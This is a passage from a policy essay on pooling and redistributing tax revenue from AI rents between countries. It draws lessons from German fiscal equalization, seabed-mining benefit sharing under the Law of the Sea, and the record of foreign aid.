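A pool that contained only tax revenue from AI rents would be much smaller. No government publishes how much it collects from AI rents, so suppose the world total were $100 billion a year and the United States had 70% of it, close to its share of AI computing power. With 4% of the world's people, the United States would have 17 times the world average AI revenue per resident. At an equalization rate of 63%, it would pay $41.5 billion, which is 59% of its AI revenue but less than half a percent of all American public revenue.

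| Donor and revenue in the pool | Capacity, multiple of average | Share given up at a 63% rate | Rate that lowers the share to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria, state and municipal revenue | 1.24 | 12% | 63% |
| United States, all tax revenue | 6.2 | 53% | 14.5% |
| The same, adjusted for local prices | 3.5 | 45% | 17% |
| United States, AI revenue only | 17 | 59% | 13% |

*The American rows are rough estimates and assume that capacity is proportional to income or, in the last row, that the United States collects 70% of AI tax revenue.*

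The $41.5 billion would almost exactly replace what rich countries cut from foreign aid in one year. Aid fell from $215.1 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025, according to the OECD (2026).

But a formula based only on AI revenue would send some of the money to the wrong countries. China has 17% of the world's people and about 10% of its AI computing power. If its share of AI tax revenue were also 10%, it would receive about $4.5 billion, most of it from the United States. Norway, one of the richest countries in the world, would also receive money. A better rule would base contributions on AI revenue and distribute the money according to population and overall income.

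### Arguments for sharing across borders

Countries can agree on a formula without sharing a language or a history. The EU applies common rules to 27 countries, and the United Nations divides its regular budget among nearly all the world's governments according to ability to pay, with a maximum of 22% for any one country. But getting governments to pay large sums under a formula is harder than agreeing on one. Much of the UN's funding is voluntary, and the United States cut the part of its aid that funds UN bodies' general budgets by 87% in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026).

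Another argument is that AI producers depend on other countries. Nvidia needs factories in Taiwan, which need machines from the Netherlands. Data centers need cheap electricity, and developers need customers. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, and Tech Policy Press suggests India could use this position to demand better terms for poorer countries generally.

A country with leverage is more likely to use it for itself than for others. Taiwan keeps the tax on TSMC's profits, and India might prefer data centers on its own territory to a fund that also pays Bangladesh. Chad has neither a chip factory nor a large market to bargain with. AI producers may have to share some of their rents because they depend on foreign suppliers and customers, but that alone won't get money to the countries that need it most.

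Importing countries can also tax AI sales without the producers' consent. Waiting could be expensive. Wossnig's simulation holds the AI rent at about an eighth of the importing country's output, which he considers conservative. If AI owners gain pricing power and their systems take over whole jobs, the rent could double to a quarter of output. Foreigners would end up owning almost all of the country's capital, instead of about 70%.

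Under a sales tax, each country keeps its own revenue. The importing countries would still need an agreement among themselves to share it, and the richer ones would have to pay.

The last argument is that nobody knows which country will lead in AI twenty years from now, so even today's leaders should want insurance. The argument is weak for the United States because it has few people relative to its share of the industry. In the $100 billion pool, it would pay $41.5 billion now. If it lost its entire AI industry and the pool stayed the same size, it would receive only $2.6 billion. It would break even only if it expected to have no AI industry 94% of the time. A German state that alternated between being rich and poor would break even if it expected to be poor about 45% of the time.

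The insurance is worth more to populous countries. China, for example, would receive $10.8 billion if it had no AI revenue. These countries could reasonably sign up early, but most of them have little to contribute.

### Arguments against

The most common objection is that the world has no parliament to set the tax and no court to make a country pay. Treaties can provide some of these powers. The EU has a court that hears cases over unpaid contributions, and the law of the sea has a tribunal that companies as well as governments can use. International courts are effective mainly when the losing country gains more by staying in the agreement than by leaving. A sharing agreement would therefore need to give donors something they could lose, such as access to a market. Norway, for example, pays poorer EU members as part of an arrangement that gives it access to the EU's single market.

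Countries could still leave an equalization agreement more easily than members can leave a federation. Most treaties let a government withdraw after giving notice, whereas a German state cannot leave Germany. AI companies can also shift profit to a country outside the agreement, though a tax on sales where the customers are would reduce this.

Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to overcome. Both governments treat AI as a matter of national security, and neither would knowingly finance the other. An agreement could exclude countries with large AI industries from receiving money, whatever their income. But both governments may also prefer to give AI access or money to their own allies, and a neutral formula would take away the influence they gain by doing so. Tech Policy Press compares benefit-sharing to foreign aid, which countries also use to compete for influence. It also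 points out that earlier sharing agreements in global health rarely gave poorer countries much in exchange for the genetic material they supplied.

Donors also worry about how recipients would spend the money. Within a country, a government that receives equalization answers to voters and courts under the same constitution as the donor. A foreign government could spend the money on its army or give it to the president's relatives. At a rate of 14.5%, the transfer would exceed what the governments of the poorest countries collect in taxes, which may make officials less responsive to their own taxpayers.

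Conditions can reduce these risks. An agreement could require published accounts and independent audits, and pay people directly where a government fails them. Donors should not judge each case themselves, or the payments would become ordinary aid. An independent body applying a few rules fixed in advance would keep the payments closer to equalization, though governments would argue over who should appoint it.

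### Sharing revenue from the seabed

Governments have already promised to share a resource worldwide. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the minerals of the deep ocean floor should benefit everyone, especially poor countries. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made seabed minerals beyond any country's jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind" and requires the International Seabed Authority to share the financial benefits fairly.

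If worldwide sharing can work anywhere, it should work for seabed minerals. The legal claim to share them is much stronger than anyone's claim to AI rents, because no country or company owned the minerals beforehand. The International Seabed Authority also has more than 170 members, a tribunal to settle disputes and the right to charge mining companies.

#### The formula

The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining*, a study from 2021, compared three formulas based on population and income. It concluded that any of them could work but preferred one that uses a geometric mean. Cooper, in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report that the Authority's finance committee discussed this July, recommends a similar one. Leaving out an adjustment for vulnerability to outside shocks, a country's share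 is proportional to:

√(*p* ÷ *y*)

Here *p* is the country's share of population and *y* is its income per resident. If two countries have the same income per resident but one has 100 times as many people, the larger one gets 10 times as much money. The formula therefore gives small countries much more per resident, which may help win their votes but is hard to justify by need.

Cooper's version resembles EU cohesion policy more than equalization. Each country's share would be a ceiling, and its government would receive money only for projects the fund approved. Governments could get up to $15,000 to prepare an application, and the fund would aim to decide within 120 days. Another part of the fund would pay for training and research centers.

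The International Seabed Authority's finance committee has still not chosen between paying countries directly and paying through such a fund. Its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) says the committee also discussed conditions on how governments spend the money.

#### The amounts

*Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (Bombaka and Tippet, 2026) estimates that the money would amount to very little. Greenpeace, which opposes deep-sea mining, commissioned the study, but its revenue estimates build on a financial model that MIT researchers made for the Authority. The estimates assume six mines that pay 2% of the value of their metals for five years and 6% after that.

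At full production, the mines would sell $16 billion of metal a year, in 2018 prices, and the Authority would collect $963 million. The study deducts $13 million for administration and a quarter of the revenue to compensate developing countries whose own mines lose business. That leaves $709 million, or about 9 cents per person worldwide. The average African country would get $3.4 million a year and the average Pacific island state $468,000. Nigeria would get $19 million, or about 8 cents per resident.

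The compensation might not be enough either. IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), a sustainable development institute's record of the Authority's latest meetings, cites a model in which mines on land lose $1.9 billion in a peak year. That is far more than the Authority would collect.

A 1971 UN report warned that dividing modest proceeds among all governments would give each very little, and noted advantages in concentrating the money on a few important programs at first. The same applies to a small AI fund, such as the $1 billion to $3 billion fund the UN Secretary-General has proposed.

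AI is a much larger source of revenue, though. Based on Nvidia's latest quarter, a 6% charge on its sales would raise about $28 billion a year, nearly 30 times what the Authority would collect from six mines. Low payouts are therefore less of a concern for AI than the Authority's trouble with compliance.

#### Compliance

Commercial mining has not begun 44 years after the convention opened for signature, so there is no money to share. The Authority's members have not finished the mining rules, and 46 countries now want a moratorium or a pause because of possible environmental damage. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*, an article on a mining news site, explains that sharing the money needs separate regulations, which are at an early stage and must be approved by the assembly of all members.

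Members do not reliably pay even the Authority's small running costs. This June, 49 members were at least two years behind, and six, which together owed only $91,263, had never paid anything. Under the convention, a member that owes two years of contributions loses its vote unless the assembly accepts that it could not pay. In July the Authority's council endorsed a procedure for applying this rule. The arrears show that losing a vote is a weak penalty, but they don't show that large donors would default, because many of the members in arrears are probably poor and would gain from any sharing.

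The United States is a more serious case. It never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. An American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied for a permit. The United States says it has not approved any applications yet. According to IISD, applications made outside the convention overlap about 80,000 square kilometers that the Authority had reserved for developing countries and for its own mining arm.

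Two other subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold exploration contracts from the Authority through Nauru and Tonga. Greenpeace says data the subsidiaries gathered under those contracts supported the American application. When the Authority asked its contractors whether they had broken the rules, these two took the matter to the law of the sea tribunal, where the case continues. An AI company could do much the same by keeping subsidiaries in countries that share revenue while moving its most profitable business to a country that doesn't.

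The Authority's members have made more progress on tax competition. Most support an "equalization measure" that would charge mining companies extra if their sponsoring country offers tax exemptions, according to IISD's *Highlights and images for 11 March 2026* (2026). It would equalize companies' tax rates instead of countries' revenue. Many members also want a share of the profit when a company sells its mining rights. A similar rule for AI could tax the gain when a company moves the rights to a model abroad.

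Another sharing rule in the convention is closer to equalization, because the money comes from a resource a country controls. A coastal state that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles offshore must pay part of their value through the Authority, which distributes the money with preference for the poorest and landlocked countries. The state pays nothing for the first five years of production, then 1%, rising by one point a year to 7%. An oil field planned off Newfoundland would probably be the first to trigger these payments.

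### The 0.7% aid target

Rich countries have a longer record with foreign aid. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on them to give 0.7% of their national income by the mid-1970s. The target has no formula for dividing the money and no penalty for missing it. The United States never accepted it.

In 2025 the main donors gave 0.26% of their gross national income in aid, according to the OECD. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the UN target of 0.7%. If every donor had met it, aid would have been about $470 billion instead of $174 billion. Donors spent about 13% of the aid they gave on refugees inside their own countries, so less than $174 billion went abroad.

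Aid is also unstable. It fell by 23% in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record, even though the world economy was growing. American aid fell by 57%, which accounted for three-quarters of the decline, and 26 of the 34 donors gave less than the year before. The OECD expects another fall of almost 6% this year. Governments can't rely on such unstable funding for recurring costs like teachers' salaries and the running of clinics.

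A national law gives aid only limited protection. Britain wrote the 0.7% aid target into law in 2015, but a government that misses it only has to explain itself to parliament. Britain cut aid to 0.5% of national income in 2021 and plans to reach 0.3% in 2027, whereas a German state could not cut its equalization contribution this way.

Donors' interests also determine where aid goes. In 2025 Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the main donors and the EU, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries together. There are good reasons to support a country at war, but a formula based on income would have divided the money very differently.

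Foreign aid has had some success. Governments have given large sums to other countries for more than sixty years, though no one could force them to, and a few small countries have exceeded the target for decades. Even after the cuts, aid is several times larger than the €20 billion that German states redistribute among themselves. Voluntary transfers could support a modest AI fund, but they are a poor way to pay for services every year, and the largest AI producer has just made the biggest aid cut by any donor on record.

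### Four possible scales

Sharing AI rents would generally be harder where it would help more. Revenue gaps are smallest within countries, which have the strongest institutions for closing them, and largest worldwide, where such institutions barely exist.

| Scale, from most to least feasible | What already exists | What AI sharing would require |
|---|---|---|
| Within a country | National taxes, courts and often a formula | A formula that counts AI revenue promptly; in the United States, a new program |
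| Within the EU | A common budget and court | Consent of every member, including Ireland |
| Among trading partners | Trade agreements and national sales taxes | A common levy, a sharing formula and a joint response to American tariffs |
| Worldwide | Voluntary aid and small UN budgets | American participation, probably Chinese too, and a penalty for leaving |

#### Within a country

Many countries with equalization systems, such as Germany, would automatically share part of their AI revenue among their regions. Their governments would mainly need to fix known faults, such as payments that fall due after the revenue is gone.

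The United States has no such system, but it once tried something similar. From 1972 to 1986, the federal government gave money to local governments, and for part of that time to states, using a formula based on population, income and how heavily they taxed their residents. Congress ended the program when federal deficits grew. A new version would need only an ordinary law and a lasting source of federal money, such as part of the corporate income tax. California, with two of the 100 Senate seats, could not easily block it, but senators from other states would have to want it enough to give up other federal spending.

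#### Within the EU

EU members already share most customs duties because goods often enter through one country on their way to customers in another. The same rule would suit AI profits for a similar reason. Some AI companies record their European sales in Ireland, though many of their customers are in other countries.

Ireland would collect €1.5 billion in tax on €10 billion of AI profit, but only about €9 million of that would reach the EU under the present rules. If members shared the tax as they share customs duties, Ireland would keep a quarter and pass on €1.1 billion.

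Ireland would certainly object, and it has a veto. It might accept a smaller share that applied only to future growth, as the Twin Cities did with commercial property. The other members would probably have to offer it something else as well. An EU arrangement is still more realistic than a new global agreement because the EU already has a budget, a court and a habit of bargaining over money.

#### Among a group of trading partners

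Countries that buy AI could each charge the same levy on AI sales and pool part of the proceeds. Suppose a rich country has 100 million people who buy $50 billion of AI services a year, and a poorer one has 400 million people who buy $10 billion. A 3% levy raises $1.5 billion in the first and $300 million in the second. If each puts a third of its revenue into a pool that is divided by population, the poorer country ends up with $680 million, more than twice what it collected, and the rich one ends up with $1.12 billion.

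The rich country's net payment is less than $4 per resident. In return, it gets a larger group of countries that can resist American retaliation together, which may be worth more to its exporters than the payment. The poorer country gets money that does not depend on an annual aid budget. Neither has to wait for the United States, or for every country, to agree.

But rich members would have little commercial reason to admit countries with small markets. The EU's rich members increased transfers when they wanted poorer ones to open their economies, and Chad offers a smaller market than Poland did. Members might also drop the levy one by one in exchange for better trade deals with Washington. To prevent this, the agreement would have to penalize leaving, perhaps by including the levy in a wider trade treaty so that a country that dropped the levy would also lose the treaty's trade benefits.

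#### Worldwide

A worldwide system would help the poorest countries most but is the least likely to be adopted. It would need the United States, which would pay most of the money, could expect almost nothing back, and has rejected weaker tax agreements. It would probably need China as well, since the United States would not hand over revenue while its main rival kept its own.

Countries would be most likely to accept an agreement that costs them little now. Governments could copy the continental shelf rule and start by contributing 1% of their AI tax revenue, with the rate rising only if that revenue became very large. Countries with high incomes or large AI industries would receive nothing. If AI tax revenue were $100 billion, the fund would receive $1 billion, enough for a pilot but not for public services. If revenue grew to $2 trillion and the rate to 7%, the fund would receive $140 billion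 a year, or about $200 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. The United States would by then be paying far more, so the agreement would have to be strong enough to keep it from leaving.
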